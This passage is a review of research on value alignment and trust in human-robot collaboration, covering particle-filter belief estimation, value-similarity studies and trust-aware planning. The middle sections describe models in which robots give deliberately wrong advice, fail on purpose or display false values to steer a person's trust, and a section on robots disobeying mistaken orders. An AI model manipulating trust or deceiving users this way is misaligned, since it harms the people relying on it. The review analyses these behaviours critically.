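To teach well, the person needs to know what the robot currently believes, so that she doesn't, for example, demonstrate caution to a robot that already considers her cautious. Earlier models of teaching in this game let her read the robot's belief directly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, and in their method she estimates the robot's belief from its actions.

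She does this with a particle filter, a technique that tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses about it. In each round, the method updates every guess as the robot would have updated its belief. It then gives more weight to guesses that better predict the robot's latest action, copies those, and drops poor ones. Suppose that in half of her guesses the robot believes she cares about exploration, and in the other half it believes she cares about time. The robot then chooses a detour that it would take 80% of the time under the first belief and 20% under the second. The first belief now has 80% of the weight.

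Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person in two cooperative scenarios, using test environments from the 2016 paper. They report that the person estimated the robot's belief more accurately than with three existing methods, and that the robot learned her values better. The simulated person usually chose the better action but sometimes made mistakes. The method failed when her choices were too random to distinguish one set of values from another.

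When the robot plans and updates its own belief, it makes the simplifying assumption that the person's estimate of that belief is already correct. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the estimate and the belief will eventually agree, but they may differ greatly early in a task, when teaching is most useful.

Li and colleagues' simulated person learns what the robot believes by seeing only its proposals, and it is also doubtful that real people could do this. In the scout game, people who saw only proposals did not get better at estimating what the scouts believed. People might do better in a simple task, but a robot could spare them most of this work by saying something like "I think you care more about time than gold."

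### Personal values and perceived similarity

The scouts' values were weights on four goals in a game. Psychologists usually mean something broader by "values", such as how much a person cares about security, tradition or helping others. Mehrotra and colleagues measured values in this broader sense with a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values.

The researchers ranked each participant's ten values and built five agents to match. The first agent promoted the participant's top two values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the bottom two. In a text-based scenario, the participant had to enter a building to rescue a hostage, and each agent gave advice beforehand. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they seemed equally competent. They differed only in a few added sentences. For example, an agent that promoted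 security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper to the police but let the participant choose the equipment.

After each agent's advice, the 89 participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The first agent should have seemed the most similar, but participants rated both the second and third as more similar. The researchers therefore dropped the five categories and analysed only the similarity ratings.

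People trusted agents more if they rated them as similar to themselves. The rank correlation was 0.46, and the similarity ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of people chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

This shows that perceived similarity and trust are correlated, but it doesn't establish which causes which. People answered both sets of questions about an agent one after the other, so someone who liked its advice could have rated it highly on both. Matching the agents to people's values could have shown cause and effect, but the matching failed.

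The failure suggests to designers that a robot could match someone's general values and still not seem similar to them. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some of people's top values, such as universalism, mattered little in a hostage rescue, while security mattered a lot. Participants may also have read different values into the agents' sentences than the researchers intended. The search-mission robot avoids the first problem by learning a weight within the task, though it never tells the player what it has learned.

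A later simulation, *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), found that language-model agents with more similar values tended to give each other higher trust scores. No people took part, and the models may have reproduced what people commonly write about trust.

### A robot that talks about values

Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, tested whether people follow a robot more if it seems to understand human values. Each of the 17 participants sat between two Furhat robots, which are talking heads with projected faces. The participant chose which of two keywords better described a set of pictures, heard each robot's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose pictures that both keywords fitted about equally well.

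In a separate part of the session, the robots described pictures. The "value-aware" robot connected them to human experience, for example by saying how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you. The other robot commented on things like the pastel colours. Afterwards, 82.4% of participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, but they didn't follow it significantly more often. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

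| Who disagreed with the person | Trials | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.83%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.02%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.73%) |

The comparison between the two robots rests on four changed answers, so it can't rule out a real difference. People hardly ever gave way to one robot when the other agreed with them, so there was little room for one robot to have more influence than the other. The keyword task also came first, so people answered at least the first seven questions before hearing either robot describe a picture.

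Participants rated the value-aware robot as more loyal than the other robot (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and higher on purity, which the questionnaire links to self-discipline. Ratings of care were identical, even though the value-aware robot had talked about caring for others. Participants also looked at the value-aware robot slightly more while it was describing a picture. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that this could be a sign of trust, but people may look at a speaker more because they find the speech more interesting.

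The clearest result, which was unrelated to values, was that people changed their answer in almost a quarter of trials when both robots disagreed with them, and took about 1.4 seconds longer than when only one disagreed. The experiment didn't test value similarity, because the value-aware robot followed a script and had no information about the participant's own values. It shows that people can notice talk about values without giving it much weight in their decisions.

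### Stated values and actual advice

A robot's advice can also fit a person's values when its stated reasons don't, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied advice and reasons separately in a study with 121 people and three chatbot advisers. The researchers measured each person's values, then presented eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the person valued less. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

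When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often chose the one that matched only their values (40%), followed by the fully matched adviser (31%) and the one that matched only their decision (29%). Familiar values seem to make unwelcome advice more attractive, or at least more interesting. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would have done, so some people may have preferred the "opposite" option all along.

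The preference faded when people chose advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was then reliably chosen more often than the others. People also became more cautious as the adviser's role grew. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult the one they chose, and in 38% when it would act for them. Park and colleagues measured these choices, not trust, and their advisers were chatbots. Still, the results suggest that voicing people's values is not enough to make them hand over control.

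They may be right to hesitate, because a robot can state values that it doesn't act on. The agents in the hostage scenario only spoke, so participants couldn't check whether an agent that praised security would protect anyone. Yuan and colleagues' scouts used the same weights to plan and to generate their explanations, which makes them much less likely to misstate their values. But the person sees only the explanation, and a robot that planned with other weights could give the same one.

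The robot's behaviour may not reveal the difference either. Suppose a search-mission robot tells the cautious player that it shares her health weight of 0.8, but plans with a fixed weight of 0.6. The two weights lead to different advice only at readings between 0.25 and 0.67, which are rare in the simulation. She could finish all forty buildings without noticing that the display was false, and she would then be wrong to trust the robot in a town with more ambiguous readings.

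To check the robot's claim, a designer could ask it for advice on a few buildings with readings around one half.

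## Robots that plan around the user's trust

A false display of values would help a robot only if its plan depended on the person's trust. When it plans, the search-mission robot considers how each recommendation would change the player's trust, which researchers call trust-aware planning. This usually favours good advice, but in some models the highest-scoring plan includes wrong advice or a deliberate failure.

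### Why wrong advice can be the best plan

Guo and colleagues (2021) simulated a search mission with 15 sites. At each site, the robot advises the person either to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time, or to go in without it. The advice succeeds if the robot recommends gear at a dangerous site or no gear at a safe one.

In the disuse model, people who distrust the robot ignore it and decide alone. The researchers also tested a reverse-psychology model, in which people follow the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise do the opposite.

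With the simulation's losses and weights, a person who meets a threat loses 61 points with the gear on and 110 without it. Suppose the robot is certain there is a threat, and the person's trust is one third, based on totals of 50 good and 100 bad experiences. A success adds 10 to the good total, and a failure adds 20 to the bad total. Under the reverse-psychology model, the robot has these options:

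| Advice | Chance that the person wears the gear | Average loss | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear (right) | 0.33 | 93.7 | 0.38 |
| Go in without it (wrong) | 0.67 | 77.3 | 0.29 |

The wrong advice saves about 16 points because a distrustful person is more likely to do the right thing after hearing it. It also lowers their trust, so they are more likely to reverse the robot's advice at the next site. When trust is 0.5, advice has no effect on what the person does. When trust is 0.1, the robot has as much influence as it would at 0.9, as long as it recommends the opposite of what it wants the person to do. The robot therefore has a reason to keep a distrustful person's trust low.

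The robot may even mislead someone whose trust is slightly above one half. Failures change trust more than successes do, so the robot can make trust very low faster than it can make it very high. The mission reward depends only on health and time, so it does not penalize misleading the person.

### What the trust-seeking reward costs

Guo and colleagues corrected the behaviour by adding a bonus to the mission reward $R_m$ at each site $k$:

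$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(A_k), \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(A_k)$ equals 1 if the advice matches what is inside the site, and 0 otherwise. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. At the first site, it would outweigh the 16 points the robot gains from wrong advice in the example. The bonus can then shrink because, if early advice raises trust above one half, honest advice becomes the better choice even without it. At the last site, the robot still misleads distrustful people.

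The table gives average results from 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Mission rewards exclude the bonus and are negative because they count losses.

| How the robot plans | Mission reward if distrustful people do the opposite | Mission reward if they decide alone | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes they do the opposite, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
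| Assumes they do the opposite, with bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes they decide alone, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people really do the opposite, the bonus lowers the score by 65 points, or about 8%. Final trust is 0.35, barely above where it started, so the bonus mostly stops the robot from driving trust down. When initial trust was 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only about three points, which could be due to chance.

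Wrong advice also helps only if distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Compared with a robot that assumes people decide alone, the misleading robot gains 110 points if they do the opposite and loses 98 if they don't. By these figures, misleading a distrustful person raises the robot's expected score only if the chance that they do the opposite is above about 47%. Guo and colleagues cite reports of people doing the opposite of what other people advise, but they did not test whether people do this with robots.

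### When the robot wants something else

In 2023, Bhat and colleagues concluded that their version of the disuse model removes this manipulation problem as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

If the robot's values differ from the person's, it can still use trust against the person's interests. In the earlier example with two buildings, a robot with equal weights first recommends sending the armoured robot to the cautious player, although its own weights slightly favour sending her in. She will probably count this as good advice and trust the advising robot more. At the second building, it advises her to go in unprotected, which she wouldn't otherwise choose. The first recommendation raises the chance that she follows this advice from 42% to 71%.

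She still does better than with a robot that ignores trust, because she gets good advice at the more dangerous building. Measured by her own weights, she loses 5.4 points on average instead of 8.0. But with a robot that shared her weights, she would lose only 4.1. The trust-seeking bonus would not solve this problem, because this robot already tries to gain her trust.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied robots whose goals the person doesn't know. They define a trusting person as someone who assumes that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them. In their main example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each gains a point for every plate on the table but loses points for carrying plates. If the person knew that carrying was easy for the robot, the robot would bring two plates each turn. Because the person doesn't know this,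 the robot brings only one. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings the next two plates. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2.

Losey and Sadigh also had 10 people balance a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pole at the start to make people take over. With the second version, people did more of the work, and the pole stayed upright less of the time. Their average agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright, which was its goal, also fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet they did not feel that they understood this robot significantly less well, so asking people whether they understand a robot may not reveal that it has misled them.

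Such influence can also help people. Losey and Sadigh suggest using it in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if a robot helps too much. In another of their simulations, both the person and the robot did better when the robot misled the person about its goals. Still, a therapist could ask a patient to do more of the work without making the robot seem less capable or willing than it is.

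More recent work tries to limit the loss of trust. The planner in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* penalises an automated car both for seeming easy to exploit and for behaving erratically. It uses the transparency of the car's behaviour as a stand-in for trust, which it does not track directly.

### Starting with the easy objects

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) tested trust-aware planning with people. A robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

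| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could not observe trust directly, so it kept a probability for each of seven trust levels. A person's letting the robot take the glass suggests high trust, while letting it take a bottle reveals little, because dropping one does no harm. The robot combined these clues with a model of how successes and failures change trust, which the researchers had fitted to data from 222 online participants. A planning problem with a hidden quantity is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

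The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass, because it was worth the most points. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of one robot or the other and chose when to step in. With the trust-aware robot, they stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot. With the trust-aware version, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. In both experiments, teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher.

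Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better because people's trust had time to build before the robot reached for the glass. But Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always moved the easy objects first without estimating trust. Such a robot might have done just as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for moving the easy objects first than for planning around estimated trust.

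The robot never failed in these experiments, so people were right to let it take the glass. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten. They allowed it to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so that dropping one would lose it little reward.

This robot first reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it shows that maximising trust does not always make a robot as useful as it could be.

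The robot here manipulated the person's trust even though the two shared the same reward, so matching values does not by itself prevent manipulation. The robot arm could not speak, so it had no direct way to warn the person about the glass, whereas the robot in the search mission can recommend against a bad option.

### Asking for help

Asking for help is a more honest option for a robot. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) let the supervised object-collecting robot mentioned earlier do this. The robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with those behind obstacles. The team gained three points if the robot succeeded and one if it asked for help, lost four if it failed, and scored nothing if the person interrupted it.

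The trust-aware robot never asked for help with easy objects. It asked for help with hard ones unless it estimated the probability of high trust at above 0.73. The comparison robot never asked. Eighteen people worked with both robots, and their median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. They also trusted the trust-aware robot more, giving it an average score of 50.7 on a questionnaire, compared with 44.9 for the other.

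This robot may have done little to manage trust. In the fitted model, people let it try a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. At those rates, a robot that considered only the current object would also switch at about 0.73. Estimating trust therefore helped the robot predict interruptions, but its plan can be explained without any attempt to change trust.

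In the same model, success with easy objects did not restore lost trust, while success with a hard object restored it with a probability of 0.64. This suggests that Chen and colleagues' strategy may work better for introducing a robot than for recovering from a failure. Each result comes from a single task. Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates for distrustful people are also uncertain, because most participants trusted the robot.

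*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) applies a similar model to a delivery robot that can respond to its failures in several ways. The person can let the robot deliver or do it manually. A manual delivery gives the robot no chance to succeed, so a distrustful person may never see that it has improved.

### Influencing perceptions, or settling for enough trust

Two proposals from 2026 would give trust a more explicit role. In one, coadaptive value alignment, Tsoi and colleagues propose rewarding an agent both for progress on the task and for the person's satisfaction, which can include trust. The agent deliberately influences the person's state of mind. If trust is falling, for example, a robot might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some efficiency to rebuild it.

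The researchers acknowledge that an agent able to influence someone for good can use the same ability to manipulate them, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They argue that ignoring this influence would not remove it, while modelling it would let designers set limits, such as on how fast an agent may change a person's trust. They have not built such limits yet, and a limit on speed would do little against a robot that misled someone slowly.

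Their reward could also give an agent an incentive to keep people's expectations low so that it can exceed them, even if people would plan better with accurate expectations. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends on expectations, so an agent may sometimes aim to exceed low ones.

The evidence so far is a preliminary case study in which students drove a four-legged robot by remote control, with instructions to drive it either competently or incompetently. Observers who did not know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This supports the modest assumption that people judge a robot by how it moves. The robot did no planning of its own, and the study did not test whether giving up efficiency repairs trust.

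In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task instead of as high as possible. A robot could raise trust that is too low, or lower trust that is too high by warning people about its limits. It could also hand more control to a person, so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt particularly favour handing over control for morally sensitive decisions, because they think people should remain responsible for deciding which values apply.

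Handing over control is the least manipulative of these options, because the robot doesn't need to change anyone's attitude. In the search mission, it could show a distrustful player the scan and let them choose without a recommendation. But the player wouldn't benefit from the robot's extra information unless the robot shared that too.

Trust satisficing is a framework that nobody has yet tested as a complete system. Webb and Hunt cite their earlier experiment with 22 people, each of whom worked with two mobile robots. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. A robot might use synchrony to detect falling trust without interrupting the mission with questions. But the correlation doesn't show that better synchrony would raise trust, and synchrony doesn't measure whether the robot deserves that trust.

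### Trust that the robot has not earned

The main objection to managing trust is that a robot may gain or keep trust it doesn't deserve. Moving three bottles successfully is little evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass safely. Even if Chen and colleagues' robot had been one that broke nine out of ten glasses, moving the bottles first would still have raised people's trust in it by the time it reached for the glass. Aiming for "enough" trust has the same weakness if "enough" means only a minimum, because a robot can reach a minimum by misleading people.

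In Guo and colleagues' model, only correct advice can raise trust, but real people may also trust a robot more if it apologizes, gives agreeable advice or acts friendly. A robot rewarded directly for a high trust rating would have a reason to use whichever of these was easiest. Guo and colleagues' bonus partly avoids this problem because it rewards correct advice instead of trust.

One reply is to make calibrated trust the target. The robot could lose points whenever trust differs from its actual ability, whether trust is too high or too low. A simple version of the score would be

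$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \sum_j (t_j - c_j)^2$$

where $t_j$ is the person's trust in the robot for one kind of task, $c_j$ is the robot's chance of succeeding at it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch matters.

Suppose a robot succeeds with 95% of bottles and 10% of glasses, and the person's trust is 0.8 for both. The sum of the squared differences between trust and success rate is 0.51. If the robot drops bottles on purpose until trust in both falls to 0.3, the sum is still 0.46, because the person now underestimates the robot with bottles. If it instead warns the person about glasses, and trust falls to 0.1 for glasses only, the sum is about 0.02. This difference would not show up in a single trust score. Chen and colleagues describe their robot as calibrating trust, but they used a single score and list that as a limitation.

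This reply works only if the robot can measure trust on the same scale as its success rate, and ordinary ratings don't use that scale. In the model fitted to Mangalindan and colleagues' data, a rating of 5 out of 10 corresponded to about an 81% probability of high trust. It would be more useful to ask the person how many of the next ten glasses they expect the robot to move safely.

The robot would also need to separate judgements of its ability from feelings about the interaction. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study, compared a robot that adapted its conversation and help to the person with one that responded only when prompted. When spoken communication broke down, the adaptive robot's advantage in trust ratings shrank, and the ratings became harder to interpret as judgements of how well it collaborated. A person's behaviour can also be hard to interpret,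 since they may reject advice because they doubt the robot's ability or because they have different priorities.

Measuring the robot's ability is just as important. The researchers set the success rates in these studies, but a robot in ordinary use would have to estimate its own. If its sensors miss some threats and its estimate doesn't account for this, it will encourage people to trust it too much while its own figures show perfect calibration. Its designers would need to test it independently, in the conditions where people use it. They would also have to measure its full ability, or it could reduce the penalty for low trust by performing worse.

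Whether advice counts as a success also depends on the person's values. A robot with equal weights could send the cautious player into a dangerous building, score this as good advice and conclude that she trusts it too little. To calibrate her trust, it would have to judge its advice by her weights, which it might have estimated wrongly. It could check without relying on its estimate by asking her afterwards whether the advice was good, given what they both knew at the time.

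## When a robot should not adopt the person's values

Most research on value alignment assumes that a robot should adopt its user's values. Bhat and colleagues point out that this may be right for the user alone, but one person's values are not necessarily best for a team's task. There are three common reasons to keep part of a robot's objective fixed. First, the person may make mistakes, or the robot may misread the person. Second, the person's priorities may endanger them or someone else. Third, several people with different values may depend on the same robot.

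### Mistaken orders and missing goals

A robot can adopt a person's values without doing everything the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an obedient robot with one that acts on its estimate of the person's preferences. In the paper's model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to take it. They share a reward function, but only the person knows its true weights, and the person sometimes gives the wrong order. The obedient robot follows every order, while the other uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from the orders, then picks the action that scores best under its estimate.

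The researchers call the difference the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = E[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

The reward $R$ uses the person's true weights. For an obedient robot, $\Delta$ is always zero, so a robot can only do better by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model of the person and plans with the average of its belief about the weights, as the search-mission robot does, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. These mistakes are random, so they affect the robot's estimate less and less over many orders, while an obedient robot carries out every mistaken order.

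Suppose the cautious player in the search mission gives the orders. At a building where the scan reads 0.9, she loses 7.2 points on average if she goes in unprotected and 2 if she waits for the armoured robot. Nine times out of ten she orders the robot to come, and the tenth time she orders it to stay away by mistake. If the robot has learned her health weight, it can ignore the mistaken order.

Suppose the armoured robot also frightens families living near some of the buildings, which loses her another eight points. She would rather enter those buildings unprotected, and she gives that order nine times out of ten. But the robot's reward function covers only health and time, so the robot treats these orders as mistakes too.

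| Dangerous buildings | Average loss if the robot obeys | Average loss if it acts on its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No families nearby | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Families nearby | 7.48 | 10.00 |
| All, if one in four has families nearby | 3.76 | 4.00 |

In the last row, she still asks for the armoured robot at 70% of dangerous buildings, so the robot has no obvious reason to doubt that she is cautious. She is better off with a robot that obeys her when families live near more than about 17% of these buildings.

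Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulation. They drew random weights for ten goals and gave the robot ten possible actions in each round. The person's consistency was equivalent to $\kappa = 0.5$ in the search-mission formula, so by a rough calculation the person ordered the best action about half the time. With the right list of goals, the robot earned more than an obedient one. As it learned, its advantage grew to the maximum possible, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the best orders. Its advantage was eventually larger with people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

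When the researchers then added irrelevant goals to the robot's list, it obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but still reached the maximum advantage in the end. When they left goals out, it obeyed too little and could do worse than an obedient robot. Giving a robot too many goals is therefore safer than giving it too few.

They also tested a way for the robot to notice when its list of goals is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the weights on its goals that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If they often would not have, the list is probably incomplete, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when goals were missing, and just as well when none were.

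The check would not help in the example with the families, because an order to go in always makes sense for someone in enough of a hurry. The check can work only in tasks where some orders fit no possible weights.

The robot may also be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that this does not affect a robot that uses the set of weights that best explains the orders, because a different error rate only multiplies all the weights by the same number. A wrong error rate can affect a robot that uses the average of its belief. The proof would not apply to the search-mission robot even if it switched to the best-fitting weights, because its weights must add up to one.

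No people took part in these simulations. Real people make some mistakes repeatedly, and a robot could learn a repeated mistake as a preference. The model also leaves out trust, yet people trusted the robot arm that complied with their joystick more than the one that ignored it. Bhat and Shi summarise the work as showing that a robot should not directly obey people who act irrationally, but they omit the condition that the robot's model must be right. Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

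*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) warns that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. It suggests that designers of safety-critical systems such as automated cars may need to limit in advance how the reward function can change. Researchers are still working out when robots should refuse orders, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this.

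### Limits on what a rehabilitation robot can adopt

A robot that does what a person wants can harm them if they want something dangerous. If a rehabilitation robot fully adopts its patients' values, a patient who wants to avoid all pain may never recover, and one who wants to progress too quickly may get injured.

A therapist could let the robot learn how much weight the patient gives to pain, but limit the weights it can use:

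$$w_{\text{used}} = \min(\max(\hat{w},\, w_{\min}),\, w_{\max})$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the robot's estimate of the patient's pain weight, and the therapist sets the two limits. In the invented example below, a session's score is $(1-w)$ times its recovery points minus $w$ times its pain points.

| Session | Recovery | Pain | Pain weights for which it scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 11 | 9 | Below 0.33 |
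| Moderate | 9 | 5 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Light | 5 | 2 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 0.71 |

With limits of 0.35 and 0.70, a patient with a weight of 0.8 gets a light session instead of none, and a patient with a weight of 0.2 gets a moderate session instead of a hard one. Patients at 0.5 and 0.6 get the same session a fully adaptive robot would give them.

These limits protect the patient only if the robot scores the sessions correctly. If it doesn't know about a torn muscle, it could recommend a harmful session at a permitted preference weight. A direct limit on force, speed or repetitions would still apply. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a control method that uses preference weights to balance following commands against yielding to contact. It also gives the robot a safe force limit, which varied between 5 and 15 newtons in training. *Coloring Between the Lines*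 (2025) lets a robot personalise only the choices that its planning constraints leave open.

The closest example of limits on the weights themselves comes from outside rehabilitation. In *Co-active Learning to Adapt Humanoid Movement for Manipulation* (2016), a robot adjusts its reward weights after user feedback and moves any weight that leaves its permitted range back inside. Several weights must stay between 1 and 100, so the robot can never completely ignore the goals they apply to. The robot learned users' preferences and applied them in new situations, which shows that learning can work within limits. But the ranges were too wide to test whether narrow limits keep people safe.

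Rehabilitation researchers have mostly limited the robot's movements or the structure of its sessions:

- The robot in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) chooses the number of repetitions, but the exercises and the number of sets follow a fixed plan based on clinical advice. After each block, it asks how hard the exercise felt. Participants role-played different levels of ability while the researchers collected data.
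- *Upper-Limb Rehabilitation with a Dual-Mode Individualized Exoskeleton Robot* (2024) describes a wearable robot that personalises its help within preset speed and joint limits. The researchers tested it with a healthy participant.
- *Personalized Rehabilitation Robotics based on Online Learning Control* (2021) reports that a controller could adapt to different people while keeping its outputs safe.
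- *ROIAL* (2020) presents a method that learned how three non-disabled people preferred an exoskeleton to walk, considering only gaits within a region meant to be safe and comfortable.

These studies show that a robot can personalise its help within limits. They provide little evidence about patients, and none about whether the limits affect trust.

The method in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) leaves a robot's trained skills unchanged and personalises how it uses them. In an experiment with a feeding robot, people were more satisfied overall with this method than with the alternatives, including one where the robot felt more personalised but did its task less well. This supports keeping a fixed core, although the experiment measured satisfaction, not trust.

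No experiment appears to have compared patients' trust in a robot with limited weights and one without limits. The limits could easily lower trust at first. The patient at 0.8 loses 0.6 points by her own weights in every light session, while any benefit she might come to value takes weeks to appear. *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* (2025) describes motivation as a major barrier to completing rehabilitation exercises. If strict limits make her give up, she goes through the pain of a few sessions and recovers very little.

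A therapist could instead judge each case during the session. The system in *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) lets a therapist guide a patient's joints remotely through an exoskeleton. The therapist can then account for differences that a preset limit would miss, but this takes up the therapist's time.

### Residents and staff who share a robot

A robot in a nursing home deals with residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives, who may want different things from it. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied this in a Swiss nursing home. They asked 23 people (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a planned robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk with them to the therapy room.

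Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to report on residents' condition when handing them over. But residents needed to be able to confide in it, and one linked trust directly to the belief that anything said to the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers generally agreed that conversations should be private, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition.

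The robot can't adapt to both residents and staff, because it must either report that a resident feels dizzy or keep quiet. Averaging their values would favour the staff, who are the larger group. Suppose each resident gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and sharing information 0.1, while each caregiver and therapist gives privacy 0.2. Across the people in the study, the average weight for privacy would be 0.39, so the robot would normally report the dizziness. A robot that learned from whoever gave it the most instructions would probably favour the staff too, since they assign its tasks.

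Zhong and Schmiedel propose that privacy should come first. If the robot notices that a resident is unwell, it asks the resident for permission to tell the caregivers. The staff's preferences can't change this rule. It needs an exception for emergencies, and it is hard to apply to a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the question. The proposal protects privacy less when a resident refuses therapy or insists on walking back alone. The robot then accepts the decision but notifies the staff, which residents might also see as surveillance.

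There are good reasons to put residents' trust first, since they have more to lose than staff and can't easily avoid a robot that works where they live. But if staff don't trust the robot, they may stop using it, and then it can't help residents either. A clear rule about what the robot reports could help both groups trust it to the right degree. Residents would know what it passes on, and staff would know that a resident may be unwell even if the robot reports nothing.

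Zhong and Schmiedel's study identifies the conflict but can't show how each rule would affect trust, because the participants were discussing a robot that was not yet doing the job. A trial would need to report trust separately for residents and staff, because an average across five residents and thirteen staff would mostly reflect the staff.

### Making misalignment acceptable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values. It describes four problems. It is unclear who may choose a robot's values. A short list of values is vague, while a long one contains conflicts. People's values change, and engineers may be unable to encode every meaning and exception. The paper concludes that getting as close as possible to full alignment is the wrong aim, because even a closely aligned robot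 could do something unacceptable.

The argument is about society's moral values and robots that keep learning new skills, so it doesn't show that a robot can't match the weight one player gives to health. But the search-mission simulation supports the doubt about whether having values close to a person's is enough, since even a small difference in weights could greatly reduce trust.

They suggest asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and set three conditions:

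- **Limited:** There are credible limits on the harm, including how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. A frequent failure that is easy to repair may be acceptable when a rare catastrophe is not.
- **Justified:** The decision to accept the risk takes account of who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- **Modifiable:** People can revise the assessment as circumstances change.

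To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing a robot in four stages:

1. Developers test its reliability and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that can't see.
2. Experts on the intended setting list what could go wrong there. They can approve the robot, reject it, require changes to the setting or send it back to the developers.
3. An organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces the robot gradually. The people affected work out which learned behaviours are acceptable, and these form an "authorized envelope".
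4. Private users get the robot, which can adapt to them only within that envelope.

The last two stages provide a way to set limits like the therapist's. In a nursing home, the envelope could include the consent rule, while the robot adapts its walking pace and small talk to each resident.

Nobody has yet tested the whole process, and van Lier and colleagues do not say who would oversee it. It also raises a problem under their own conditions, because if robots learn by trial and error in hospitals, patients bear risks that mainly benefit people who later use the robots at home.

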